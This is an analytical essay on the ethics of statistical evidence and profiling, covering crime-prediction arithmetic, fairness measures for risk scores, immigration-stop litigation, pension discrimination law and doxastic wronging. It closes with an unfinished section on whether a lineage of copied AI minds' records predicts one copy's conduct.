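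A defender of profiling can point out that stopping other people would be even less efficient. Finding 10 offenders outside the group would take about 10,000 stops, and 9,990 of the people stopped would be innocent. For a given number of arrests, profiling therefore disturbs fewer innocent people in total. But they all come from the same group, and their burden grows with each stop. This matters little if a stop means a few seconds at a scanner, but a great deal if officers pull people from their cars at gunpoint.

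### Can profiling increase crime?

Accurate profiling may not even reduce crime. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that its effect depends on how strongly each group responds to policing, as well as how often its members offend. If the police search one group more, they have fewer searches left for everyone else, who may then commit more crime.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A town has 100,000 residents, 20,000 of whom belong to the profiled group, and the police can search 10,000 people a year. At first they search a tenth of each group. Then they shift 4,000 searches from other residents to the profiled group. Its members respond weakly, and their offence rate falls from 8 to 7 percent. Other residents notice that they are now searched half as often, and their rate rises from 4 to 5 percent.

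| | Equal search rates | Profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of the profiled group | 2,000 (10%) | 6,000 (30%) |
| Searches of other residents | 8,000 (10%) | 4,000 (5%) |
| Offenders in the profiled group | 1,600 (8%) | 1,400 (7%) |
| Offenders among other residents | 3,200 (4%) | 4,000 (5%) |
| All offenders | 4,800 | 5,400 |
| Offenders caught | 480 | 620 |

The number of offenders rises by 600. The police might still think the policy is a success, because they catch 140 more offenders with the same number of searches.

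The sizes of the two groups do not affect the result. Each extra search of the profiled group prevents 0.05 offences (200 fewer offenders for 4,000 more searches), while each search taken away from other residents allows 0.2 more (800 for 4,000). Each search the police move therefore adds a net 0.15 offences, so moving 4,000 searches adds 600.

However, profiling increases crime in this example only if the profiled group's response to searches, in percentage terms, is less than half as strong as that of other residents. The profiled group starts with twice the offence rate, so if both groups cut their offending by the same percentage when searches increased by the same amount, each extra search would prevent twice as many offences in the profiled group, and profiling would reduce crime. Harcourt thought that people with few legal ways to earn a living might well respond less, but there is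 little reliable evidence on how different groups respond. The example also leaves out any crimes that the police prevent by locking up the offenders they catch.

Harcourt's argument therefore shows only that a difference in offence rates is not enough to establish that profiling reduces crime, not that profiling usually increases it. Risse and Zeckhauser's case depends on both the difference in offence rates and the reduction in crime. Whether or not profiling reduces crime, innocent members of the profiled group are searched more often. If the police choose people at random within each group every year, a member of the profiled group has a 97 percent chance of being searched at least once in ten years, compared with 40 percent for other residents.

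### How policing changes the record

Profiling also affects the records the police use to calculate the next profile. When they searched both groups equally, the records accurately reflected the ratio between the groups' offence rates. The profiled group had twice the offence rate of other residents, and the police caught twice as many offenders per head in it (0.8 percent of its members against 0.4 percent of the others).

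After a year of profiling, the police have caught 420 members of the profiled group (2.1 percent) and 200 other residents (0.25 percent). The group now appears to offend more than eight times as often as other residents, although the real ratio has fallen to 1.4. Its members commit 26 percent of the offences but make up 68 percent of the people caught. If the police now divide their searches in proportion to last year's catches, they will search the group even more, an effect Harcourt calls a ratchet.

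The police could avoid this mistake by counting offenders per search instead of per resident. They would then get the true rates, 7 percent for the profiled group and 5 percent for other residents. But this works only if officers choose people at random within each group. If they search other residents only when they see something suspicious, those searches will find offenders more often than random searches would, and the police will overestimate that group's rate.

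In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a predictive policing algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. A national survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police had recorded drug crime mostly in a few poor and largely non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods and targeted black residents about twice as often as white residents.

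A profile of this kind can predict arrests very well because the police make arrests where they look. Testing whether it also predicts crime requires evidence that does not depend on where the police look, such as surveys or reports from victims. Even victims' reports can be skewed, because groups that trust the police less may report fewer of the crimes against them.

### Equal predictive values or equal error rates?

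Even with perfect records, a risk score can be fair to two groups by one common measure and unfair by another. ProPublica made this conflict famous in 2016 with a study of COMPAS, the score in the Loomis case, in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of the black defendants higher-risk, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants. Its developer replied that black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates.

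Both claims can be true. Suppose a score flags some people as dangerous in two groups of 1,000. 400 people in Group A will reoffend, and 200 in Group B will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders among flagged people | 360 of 600 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Reoffenders among unflagged people | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Flagged people among non-reoffenders | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
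| Unflagged people among reoffenders | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The first two rows show that the score's predictive values are the same for both groups. A flagged person has a 60 percent chance of reoffending in either one. But the error rates in the last two rows are very different. A harmless member of Group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of Group B.

Bayes' rule explains why this usually happens. The likelihood ratio of a flag depends only on the error rates, so if those are equal, a flag multiplies each group's base odds by the same number. The base odds of reoffending are 2 to 3 in Group A and 1 to 4 in Group B, so the odds for flagged people have to differ too. If the score flagged 80 percent of reoffenders and 20 percent of non-reoffenders in each group, the likelihood ratio would be 4. A flagged person would have a 73 percent chance of reoffending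 in Group A and a 50 percent chance in Group B. Both measures can be equal only if the groups have the same base rate or the score makes no mistakes.

Hinsch calls the usual conclusion the "impossibility of fairness" thesis and worries that it lets companies pick whichever measure suits them. He thinks a fair procedure requires equal predictive values but not equal error rates. He now considers the different view he held in his earlier chapter mistaken.

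One of his reasons is that error rates depend on knowledge that nobody has when using the score. The 40 percent in Group A applies to people who will not reoffend, but a judge who knew who they were would not need a score. The judge knows that the score has flagged someone, and the predictive value is the chance that the flag is right. He also argues that unequal error rates may simply reflect unequal base rates, so one has to look at a score's predictive values anyway to find out whether it is biased.

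Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows he is not a terrorist. The passenger can work out his risk of a false alarm from the error rate for innocent people, but the security staff cannot be sure he is innocent. Hinsch sees no general duty to act on what people know about themselves rather than on what we have reason to expect from them.

That is a good answer to a passenger who wants the staff to take his word, but a less convincing reason to ignore error rates when choosing the screening rule. We can see that a rule gives innocent members of one group four times as many false alarms without knowing which passengers are innocent. Di Bello and O'Neil's argument about unequal risks of mistaken conviction relies on the same point of view.

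The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives another defense of error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal predictive values bear on what we should believe about people, while fairness concerns how we treat them. She pays particular attention to the ratio between the two kinds of mistake. In the example, the score wrongly flags 240 members of Group A and misses 40, a ratio of 6 to 1. In Group B, it makes 80 mistakes of each kind. If the court jails everyone flagged, it jails six harmless members of Group A for every dangerous one it releases, but only one in Group B. Hellman treats such a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof of it.

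Brian Hedden described a case in 2021 in which people receive coins with different biases and enter one of two rooms at random. A forecaster who knows each coin's exact bias will usually have different error rates for the two rooms, because one room happens to contain more coins that favour heads. That difference doesn't seem unfair to anyone. But a randomly assigned room is not much like a race or a neighbourhood, and the coin forecasts don't affect whether anyone goes to jail.

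The disagreement is partly about whether the complaint concerns fair procedure or distributive justice. Hinsch does take the 240 people into account, since he thinks a scoring practice must also impose proportionate burdens on individuals and be compatible with a just distribution of burdens in society. But he treats these as requirements of distributive justice. He points out that the same low credit rating can hurt a poor person much more than a well-paid professional. On his view, equal predictive values would show that the score does not discriminate, but using it could still be unjust.

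Equal predictive values are also only as reliable as the arrest records behind them. Suppose the police rearrest 30 percent of the flagged people in each group, but catch half of the reoffenders in Group A and a third of those in Group B. Then 60 percent of the flagged people in Group A reoffended, compared with 90 percent in Group B. The score looks fair in the arrest records, but a flag overstates the danger from Group A relative to Group B.

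Hinsch thinks that leaving race and sex out of the score cannot work, because a large set of data will contain other facts that identify the same people. Excluding these traits can also harm the group it is meant to protect. Women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average, but they pay the same premiums as men where insurers are not allowed to consider sex.

### Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo

The conflict between base rates and individual suspicion reached the US Supreme Court in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025). Federal agents had raided car washes, bus stops, farms and shops around Los Angeles to find people who were in the country illegally. In July 2025, a district judge temporarily prohibited stops based only on four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a certain kind of place, and doing a certain kind of work. In September, the Supreme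 Court suspended her order while the government appealed.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh was the only member of the majority to give reasons. He started from the government's estimate that 10 percent of the region's 20 million people were there illegally. Many of them look for work in certain places, do jobs that require no paperwork and speak little English. He agreed that ethnicity alone cannot justify a stop, but thought that these facts together could give an agent "reasonable suspicion", a standard that can be met at a probability well below one half. He also doubted that the plaintiffs were entitled to seek such a broad order, because they could not show that agents were likely to stop them again.

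Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that suspicion cannot rest on facts that describe a very large group of presumably innocent people. About 47 percent of the region's population is Hispanic or Latino. Even if all of the 2 million were Latino, which is certainly an exaggeration, they would make up only 21 percent of the region's 9.4 million Latinos, so at least 79 percent would be there legally.

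The other factors could raise that probability, but nobody gave the court a figure for people who fit all four. Sotomayor noted that language adds little to ethnicity because the two are so closely connected. Treating them as separate reasons for suspicion would repeat the mistake in Collins, where the prosecutor multiplied the probabilities of a beard and a mustache. She also thought low-paid work does little to distinguish people, because legal residents do the same jobs.

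Sotomayor's position does not exclude statistics altogether. The government imagined a workplace known to have hired 100 people without legal status the week before. She answered that the order would not prevent a stop there, because agents would have an extra fact about that employer. But agents using that fact would still be relying on a base rate, the share of workers at that site without legal status. The reference class is much narrower, though, and the evidence comes from the site itself rather than from a general idea of what car washes are like.

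The two justices also disagreed about how much a stop harms an innocent person. Kavanaugh assumed that the questioning is usually brief and that legal residents can leave promptly. Sotomayor described Jason Gavidia, an American citizen who told agents three times that he was American. When he could not immediately name the hospital where he was born, they pushed him against a fence and twisted his arm. Agents also came four times in nine days to a car wash managed by another citizen. Illegal presence is much more common in Los Angeles than the offence in the 1 in 100 example, which weakens an objection based only on the number of innocent people stopped. The way agents treat those people is grounds for a stronger objection.

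The case continued in the lower court. In September 2026, according to ACLU SoCal's *Federal Court Blocks Unlawful Warrantless Immigration Arrests in Southern California* (2026), a judge prohibited warrantless immigration arrests unless agents first assess whether the person is likely to escape. In October, the US District Court for the Central District of California found in its *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove that the government has a policy of stopping people just because they look Latino, or Latino and working class. One witness said he expected illegal workers in an area because of "older Hispanic males" who were "just hanging around".

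The court relied on the Fourth Amendment, which requires agents to have reasonable suspicion about the particular person, and the Fifth, which forbids them to choose whom to stop by race alone. A higher base rate would not help the government satisfy the Fifth Amendment rule, because that rule does not depend on the numbers.

Matthews (2026), in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California*, reports that the order covers Los Angeles and six surrounding counties but not border checkpoints or ports of entry. The judge, Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong, said she had evidence that was not part of the earlier proceedings, including body-camera footage and text messages. *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026) reports that she also partly certified a class of people affected by the stops. Her order is preliminary, and the government has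 appealed. The Department of Homeland Security denies racial profiling.

### Predicting crime from personal data

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. The law's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car among the characteristics that cannot be the sole basis for such an assessment. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link that person to criminal activity.

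The law thus distinguishes profiles from case-specific evidence much as Di Bello and colleagues do. The ban applies whether or not the prediction is accurate. But because of the word "solely", a system that combines a profile with other relevant information may be legal. The ban also does not generally apply to forecasts about places, even though the records used to make them can have the same faults as Oakland's.

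Amnesty International wants AI risk-profiling systems banned. It says they are discriminatory and may produce misleading results that violate international human rights law (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). Better data might fix the misleading results, but an accurate system could still be discriminatory if it puts most of the burden on innocent members of one group.

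In the United States, federal agents use personal data to choose drivers for the police to stop. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified two Border Patrol units, in Washington state and Texas, that analyse financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police. In May 2026, one of these units flagged Kyle Olson as he drove across Montana. A state officer stopped him, citing an obstructed licence plate. Olson had cannabis products in the car, and prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute.

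Olson learned of the unit's role only from a document he received during his court case. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) quotes the agent's explanation that the data suggested "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Techdirt describes the data as bank records collected in bulk. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* reports that the agency has refused to say how it obtained them.

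Travel can also make a driver a target. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) describes Grace Knowles, who was on a road trip between jobs when an officer stopped her for staying too long in the left lane. The officer doubted that she had been in New Orleans because the plate readers had no record of her there. After she showed him a pamphlet from a museum she had visited, he told her that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns.

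In these stops, the police still judge a driver by a group, the people whose payments or journeys look similar. The stops may look more individual than the ones in Los Angeles because spending and travel, unlike ethnicity or place of birth, are a person's own conduct. If drug couriers are rare in the group, most of the drivers the police stop will be innocent, as in the city with 49,500 innocent members of the profiled group. Olson did have drugs in his car, but one success doesn't show how many other drivers fit the same pattern. To estimate that, someone would have to count the stops in which police found nothing, which is hard for an outsider when the officer records an obstructed plate or a slow lane change as the reason.

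## What does it mean to treat someone as an individual?

People who object to profiling often say they want to be treated as individuals. Hinsch imagines an ambitious young woman who would never leave a job to raise children or support a spouse. If an employer doubts her because other women do leave, she may answer, "Don't judge me by my group!" But if the employer relies on her references and exam results instead, he is still judging her by groups. He assumes that people with good grades usually work well and that people praised by a former manager usually deserve it, though there are exceptions to both.

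Shin (2016) points out in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups* that any selection by a criterion sorts people into those who meet it and those who don't. A university that rejects everyone who has not finished high school judges applicants by group membership, and so does a choir that excludes the tone-deaf. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) describes a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store, sees a stranger in an official-looking uniform and expects help. The stranger could be a customer on a lunch break, but the child wrongs nobody even if she is mistaken. Any theory that condemns all such judgments has what Beeghly calls the "problem of absurdity".

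In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson thinks the moral demand to treat people as individuals is a demand to respect their individuality. He distinguishes this from a thin sense of the phrase, which only involves making finer distinctions between cases. For example, the player David James praised the football manager Harry Redknapp for treating everyone as an individual because Redknapp decided on training case by case. A town can treat dogs as individuals in the same thin sense by testing each dog instead of banning a breed.

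### Women's pensions

*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1978, is a good test of these ideas because nobody disputed that women on average lived a few years longer than men. The Department paid a retired woman the same monthly pension as a man with the same age, salary and years of service, so women on average collected more in total. It therefore made women contribute 14.84 percent more than comparable men. It deducted the contributions from their pay, so a woman took home less than a man on the same salary.

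The court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. Many women die sooner than the average man. Suppose, using invented figures, that retired women live another 18 years on average and retired men another 15, and that both lifespans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 years. About 35 percent of the women will then die sooner than the average man, having paid extra throughout their careers and received nothing for it.

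The Department replied that it could not know in advance which women these were, and that without the surcharge men would subsidise women. If men and women earned the same on average, a single rate that raised the same total would have cost each man only about 2.5 percent more and each woman about 11 percent less. The court answered that group insurance always involves subsidies. Healthy workers pay for the sick, and unmarried workers pay towards the pensions of married ones. It said that "nothing more than habit" makes one subsidy seem less fair than another.

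The thin sense of individual treatment cannot explain this decision, because a single rate for everybody is less individual than the Department's plan, which distinguished between two groups with different costs. Shin's explanation is that antidiscrimination law forbids only a short list of classifications. An employer with an irrational dislike of people from St. Louis probably does not violate it. Sex and race are on the list because of persistent unjust inequality between the groups, so a rule that protects "persons, not groups" exists partly out of concern for certain groups.

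The *Manhart* judges left open the possibility that employers could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market, where insurers might pay women less per month. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, the Supreme Court (1983) ruled that an employer may not itself offer pensions that pay women less per month through insurers it has chosen. These rulings settle the law, but not what moral complaint, if any, a woman had against the Department.

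### Using all the information

In 2011, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that one person treats another as an individual if and only if all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not, informs the treatment. This definition avoids the problem of absurdity, because the lost child has no better information than the uniform.

The Department fails this test, at least if it could easily have learned more. It based its figure of 14.84 percent on sex alone, and the court noted that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the difference in lifespan. A more conscientious employer would treat its workers as individuals on this definition by keeping sex in the calculation and adding smoking, blood pressure and the age at which each worker's parents died. A woman would still pay more than a man who was like her in every other respect. The court's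 remedy was the opposite, a single rate that ignores all of this information and so does even worse on this test than the surcharge.

The definition also leaves open why the failure should matter. Beeghly observes that someone who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat the cup as an individual, but does nothing wrong, so something about people has to explain why failing to treat them as individuals is different. Eidelson, quoted in Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, similarly objects that the definition turns a particular way of mistreating someone into a general duty to be careful with evidence.

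Lippert-Rasmussen can accept much of this, because he does not think that failing to treat people as individuals is wrong in itself. In *Private Discrimination* (2006), he argues that discrimination is bad because of its consequences, which are worse the worse off its victims are. On that view, we should judge the surcharge in *Manhart* by who loses and how badly off they are. Women who die soon after retiring are badly off, and the surcharge makes them worse off. But men who die soon after retiring also lose most of what they paid in, and they pay slightly more under a single rate.

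### Respecting a person's choices

Eidelson's own account starts from autonomy, a person's capacity to shape her own life. On this account, treating her as an individual has two conditions. First, we must give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used that capacity, if the evidence is relevant and reasonably available. Second, if we are judging her choices, we must not disparage her ability to make them.

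In Beeghly's example of the condition about choices, someone at a party expects a woman to pick up a baby. If he thinks that biology compels women to love babies, he treats her as having no choice, even if she does pick the baby up. If he thinks only that most women love babies, he accepts that she may choose not to. Using a base rate therefore does not by itself violate the condition.

In *Manhart*, the condition about choices hardly applies, because the Department was predicting deaths, not decisions. The condition about evidence gives some women an odd complaint. A woman who had smoked for thirty years could say that the Department ignored a choice that probably made her pension cheaper, but the same argument would count against a man who had never smoked. Eidelson also holds that respect never requires anyone to exclude true and relevant facts, so the Department could have answered the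 complaint by adding smoking to its formula while keeping sex as a factor.

The account fits jury selection better, because there the prediction is about what people will think. A prosecutor who treats race as settling how jurors will judge disparages their ability to make up their own minds, though one who makes a cautious estimate may not. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the Supreme Court stopped prosecutors from rejecting black jurors on the assumption that their race would affect their judgment. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that all groups have particular sympathies and that such a rejection dishonours nobody. Eidelson thinks the court never made clear whether such predictions are disrespectful in themselves or only by social convention, like a raised middle finger.

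A convention of that kind might support the *Manhart* ruling. The judges worried that sorting workers by sex tends to preserve traditional assumptions about women, which can happen even when the table is accurate. But the objection then depends on how people interpret the table, and would disappear if they stopped attaching any meaning to it.

Eidelson also argues that ignoring people's group membership can fail to treat them as individuals. In a racially biased society, the same school record may reflect more effort from a black student than from a white one. An admissions officer who refuses to consider race may therefore misread what a black student has made of her own life.

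Munch and Knudsen object that one can violate a person's autonomy without ignoring her individuality, for instance by wrongfully locking her up. They propose that treating someone as an individual means attending to her agency, which consists of the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause what she does. They compare a father who asks a stranger in a white coat to help his sick son with an admissions officer who discards an application because the applicant's name suggests a racial group with more crime. Being a doctor explains both why someone wears the coat and why she would help. They argue that race does not explain either the name or any future crime in that way.

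This captures a real difference, but it does not support the women in *Manhart*, since how long someone lives is mostly not an action. It also implies that people could complain of being treated only as individuals, which the usual slogan about individuals and groups obscures. For example, if two students apply jointly to a college that teaches in teams, and the college scores them separately without reading their joint letter, it overlooks what they do together.

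### One failure or several?

Beeghly doubts that any single reading can identify all wrongful stereotyping. Her test case is set during a 1965 protest at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter that refused to serve young people who looked gay or gender non-conforming. A man rides past on a bus and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He grew up in a closed sect and cannot get off to talk to them, so he may have no better information reasonably available. He also believes they chose their way of life, so he does not deny that they can choose. He passes both Lippert-Rasmussen's test and Eidelson's, but Beeghly is sure he wrongs the protesters.

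She concludes that failing to treat people as individuals is sometimes wrong, but only because of some deeper wrong such as disrespect, and that many wrongful stereotypes do not involve this failure. In a short account of her book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, Beeghly (2025) adds that the wrongs of stereotyping come in clusters and that individualistic ones are "only ever part of the story". The *Manhart* opinion fits this pattern because it contains three separate complaints: lower take-home pay, the lack of compensation for women who die early, and the survival of old assumptions about the sexes.

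In her *Book Review*, Puddifoot (2026) objects that such a list gives people who disagree no way to settle their dispute. That is a limitation in the pension case. The Department could add the unfairness of charging men for pensions that women will collect, and Beeghly's theory gives no way to weigh that wrong against the others. But a list of wrongs may be correct without providing a way to weigh them.

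### Penalties that nobody could avoid

Jorgensen argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021) that the right to individual treatment is a claim to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. An innocent person's claim against extra burdens is not weakened by the crimes of others in his demographic group. In her view, the criminal law may use a predictive factor only if people can control it, they can find out that officials use it, and any unavoidable burden it creates brings greater benefits to the people who bear it.

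Many risk scores fail the first condition. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, lists parental neglect, domestic violence and relatives' crimes among the facts that can raise an offender's score. Nobody can choose their parents. Drivers whom the police stop because of their travel patterns have a different complaint, since they could take another road but do not know which journeys look suspicious.

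Officials often defend secrecy by saying that criminals would otherwise learn to avoid the warning signs. Jorgensen replies that this matters only if a sign is easy to avoid and avoiding it leaves the crime just as easy to commit. If the police look out for large purchases of ammonium nitrate, which bomb-makers use, then publishing that fact makes bombs harder to build and lets a farmer explain his order.

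Jorgensen intends her conditions for criminal law, where the state can take away a person's freedom, but they can also be applied to the Department. Its employees knew about the surcharge, but no woman could avoid it by her own conduct. Whether she got enough in return depends on when the return is assessed. On the day she was hired, the surcharge roughly matched the extra pension she could expect. By the time she died, she had gained or lost by it, and the judges had in mind the women who lost. Even a surcharge that matched the extra pension would not satisfy Jorgensen, since she requires the benefits to outweigh the burden.

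Her reading explains better than the others why sex is a worse basis for a charge than smoking. It is less clear that control should matter so much outside criminal law. Nobody can control their age, but few people object when life insurers charge the old more than the young, perhaps because everyone who lives long enough is at some point in both groups, which is not true of sex.

Some writers think prediction is unacceptable in punishment under any conditions. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, builds on Jorgensen's work to argue that predictive punishment is incompatible with negative retributivism, the view that nobody should be punished more than they deserve. Lengthening a sentence because of a high risk score punishes an offender partly for crimes he has not committed. One can accept this argument and still allow a judge to use the score to shorten a sentence.

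### Does a verdict on statistics deny free choice?

A person can still prove a forecast wrong, but a defendant on trial has already acted. The legal scholar David Wasserman argued in *The Morality of Statistical Proof and the Risk of Mistaken Liability* (1991) that inferring a defendant's act from what others did insults him. In a sentence that Munch and Knudsen quote, Wasserman says that such reasoning ignores a person's "capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past". Because he includes the person's past, his objection applies to a defendant's own earlier convictions as well as to other people's crimes.

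The idea has Kantian roots. According to the talk abstract *Persons as Things*, Kant thought we must recognise one another as beings who act on their own conception of laws, and not only as things whose behaviour laws predict. Philosophers likewise want colleagues to engage with their arguments rather than treat the arguments as evidence of what is fashionable in west coast departments.

The legal scholar Amit Pundik argues, notably in *Freedom and Generalisation* (2017), that a court contradicts itself if it finds someone culpable by inferring his act from a generalisation about how people like him behave. On his account, the court assumes that the person acted freely when it finds him culpable, but treats his act as the product of some factor that determined it when it relies on the generalisation.

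One reply is that free choices can be predictable. Someone may be confident that an honest friend will refuse a bribe and still give her credit for refusing, because the refusal expresses what she values. The philosopher Antony Duff, whom Jorgensen quotes, accepts something similar while defending the autonomy of defendants. He says observers might think it very likely that a member of a high-risk group "will have determined himself as a criminal", but he argues that the state may not treat the man as dangerous until his own criminal conduct shows that he is. Duff's objection is about how the state should treat citizens, and it doesn't depend on a conflict between prediction and freedom.

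Pundik's argument also seems weaker against the standard examples than against profiles. The organisers of Cohen's rodeo need no theory of why people climb fences. If they pick one of the 1,000 spectators at random, the chance that he did not pay is 0.501, even if every choice was completely free, because the figure counts choices already made, including his. The blue bus case is about who owned a vehicle and involves no prediction about anyone's choice. A burglary profile, however, applies figures from other burglaries to one they may not include, which works only if something makes people with the profile more likely to choose burglary.

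Evidence of motive works the same way. Suppose 60 percent of people who murder a relative stood to inherit from the victim, but only 10 percent of innocent relatives did (again, invented figures). A nephew's place in the will then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of his guilt. The evidence counts against him only because people with something to gain kill more often than people without. If relying on such regularities denies his freedom, courts should also exclude evidence of motive, which almost nobody thinks they should do.

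A defender of the autonomy argument can answer that a motive is a reason for which the nephew might have acted, so to ask whether he killed for money is to treat him as someone who acts for reasons. His age or ethnicity is not normally a reason for him to do anything. This distinction is plausible and close to what Munch and Knudsen mean by attention to agency. But a defender who relies on it gives up the general claim that using predictive evidence means treating a choice as determined, and can object only to evidence that doesn't concern a person's reasons.

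The argument is also less convincing for predictions that help the defendant. English judges tell juries that a clean record may make it less likely that the defendant committed the offence. Jurors who reason this way use his past to infer what he freely chose to do, but few defendants would complain that this demeans them. They may object to the opposite inference more because of the harm of a conviction than because of their freedom.

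### Can a belief wrong someone?

In the cases so far, someone has acted on a judgment about a person, such as by taking money from her pay or sending her to prison. Some philosophers think a belief can wrong a person even if the believer never acts on it. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic who resists drinking at a reception where a guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his spouse smells the wine and concludes that he has started drinking again. Her evidence is quite good, but he may feel she owes him an apology for what she believed.

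This is puzzling if beliefs should follow only the evidence. One possible solution is moral encroachment, the view that how much evidence a person needs before she may believe something depends on the moral stakes. The smell of wine might be enough evidence to believe that a stranger has been drinking, but not to believe that a husband has broken eight months of sobriety. The belief that wrongs the husband is then also unjustified, so morality never forbids a belief that the evidence fully supports.

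The simplest version of moral encroachment sets a probability threshold for belief that rises with the harm a mistaken belief would do, as in Shaviro's calculation for criminal trials. But a strong enough statistic would pass that threshold. Many defenders of moral encroachment want to say that a woman at John Hope Franklin's club should not have taken him for an attendant even if 99 percent of the black people there had been attendants.

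Sarah Moss's version avoids thresholds. She argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a generalisation. Once that possibility is relevant, a statistic cannot rule it out, however high the percentage, and so cannot give knowledge. Jorgensen's earlier work, published under the name Renée Bolinger, puts more weight on who suffers from mistakes. As she summarises it, statistical evidence adds little to a justified estimate, but its errors fall on particular demographic groups, so relying on it does more harm than good in the long run.

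In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), Georgi Gardiner criticises the view. Her main example is someone who sees a woman at a firm and thinks that she is probably an administrative assistant, because most women there are. Gardiner thinks that we can recognise what is morally wrong with such beliefs by looking at the understanding that surrounds them, without letting morality change how much evidence they need. A colleague who knows that the firm rarely promotes women, and thinks this unjust, may make the same estimate as one who assumes that women belong in junior jobs, but only the second has a morally objectionable outlook.

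This is persuasive for estimates that include the word "probably". If most women at the firm are assistants and the observer knows nothing else, the estimate is correct, and it is hard to see how higher stakes could make it incorrect. In many real cases, the belief already fails ordinary standards of evidence. For example, the woman who gave Franklin her coat check overlooked his lack of a uniform. Moral encroachment also faces a difficulty when the stakes are high on both sides. Refusing to believe a woman's report of an assault may wrong her, and believing it may wrong the man she accuses. If both beliefs need more evidence, moral encroachment implies that one should suspend judgment, but the woman may feel wronged by that too.

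None of this helps the employees in *Manhart* much, because the Department didn't need to believe anything about any particular woman. It could set the surcharge believing only that women live longer on average, so if it wronged the employees, it did so by charging them more.

Blame is different because it is directed at a particular person. In *Statistical Resentment* (2021), Enoch and Spectre imagine learning that 95 percent of one's co-workers badmouth each other. That does not justify resenting a particular colleague, although a reliable friend's report that she did it could. Even 99 percent does not seem to be enough. Lara Buchak had described a similar case in which a phone disappears from a room containing only Jake and Barbara. If men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, the probability that Jake took it is about 0.91, but blaming him on that basis would be wrong.

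Enoch and Spectre look for a single explanation that covers resentment, belief and legal verdicts, and admit that they do not find a fully adequate one. That counts against treating all three as one demand for individual evidence. Resentment may have to be a response to something a particular person has done, which the figure of 95 percent does not show about any one colleague. Caution does not require this, so someone who hears that 95 percent of her colleagues don't keep secrets can reasonably stop telling secrets to any of them, including the few who would have kept them.

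## When do other copies' records predict what one copy will do?

The colleagues who badmouth each other are different people who share a workplace, so a figure about most of them leaves much uncertain about any one of them. A group of copies has much more in common. A copied mind is a digital mind duplicated from a stored state. It could be a brain emulation, which is a computer model detailed enough to reproduce how a particular person's brain works, or another kind of AI system. All the copies that descend from one stored state form a lineage, and its members are sibling copies. The lineage record is what people know about the combined past conduct of all its members.

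An exact copy starts with its original's dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. A mind's next action depends on its internal state, what it encounters and perhaps chance. Copying duplicates the internal state, so two new copies in the same situation have the same probability of each possible response, though chance may still lead them to act differently. If new copies steal in 2 percent of such situations, each copy's own risk of stealing in one is also 2 percent. The insurer in Dawid's example could not infer Sam's own risk this way, because the people it matched to him were not identical to him in every relevant respect.

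### How copies come apart

Copies match exactly only at the moment of copying. After that, they have different experiences and form different memories, which can change their dispositions. Their circumstances can also differ. One copy may be told to finish quickly no matter what, have tools that let it move money, or work where nobody checks. A copy without access to money has a clean record for theft because it never had the chance to steal.

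Copies of a current language model diverge less than copies of a person would. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so each new session starts from the same state. Experience is kept only in the text the model is working with and in any notes its operator saves for later. A brain emulation would presumably keep learning as a person does, so its copies would grow more different the longer they ran.

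Chance can make the records of identical copies diverge. In Dawid's example, the student Karl's confidence depends on his earlier results and affects his later ones. A hundred copies of Karl would therefore start with the same chance of passing but end up with very different records.

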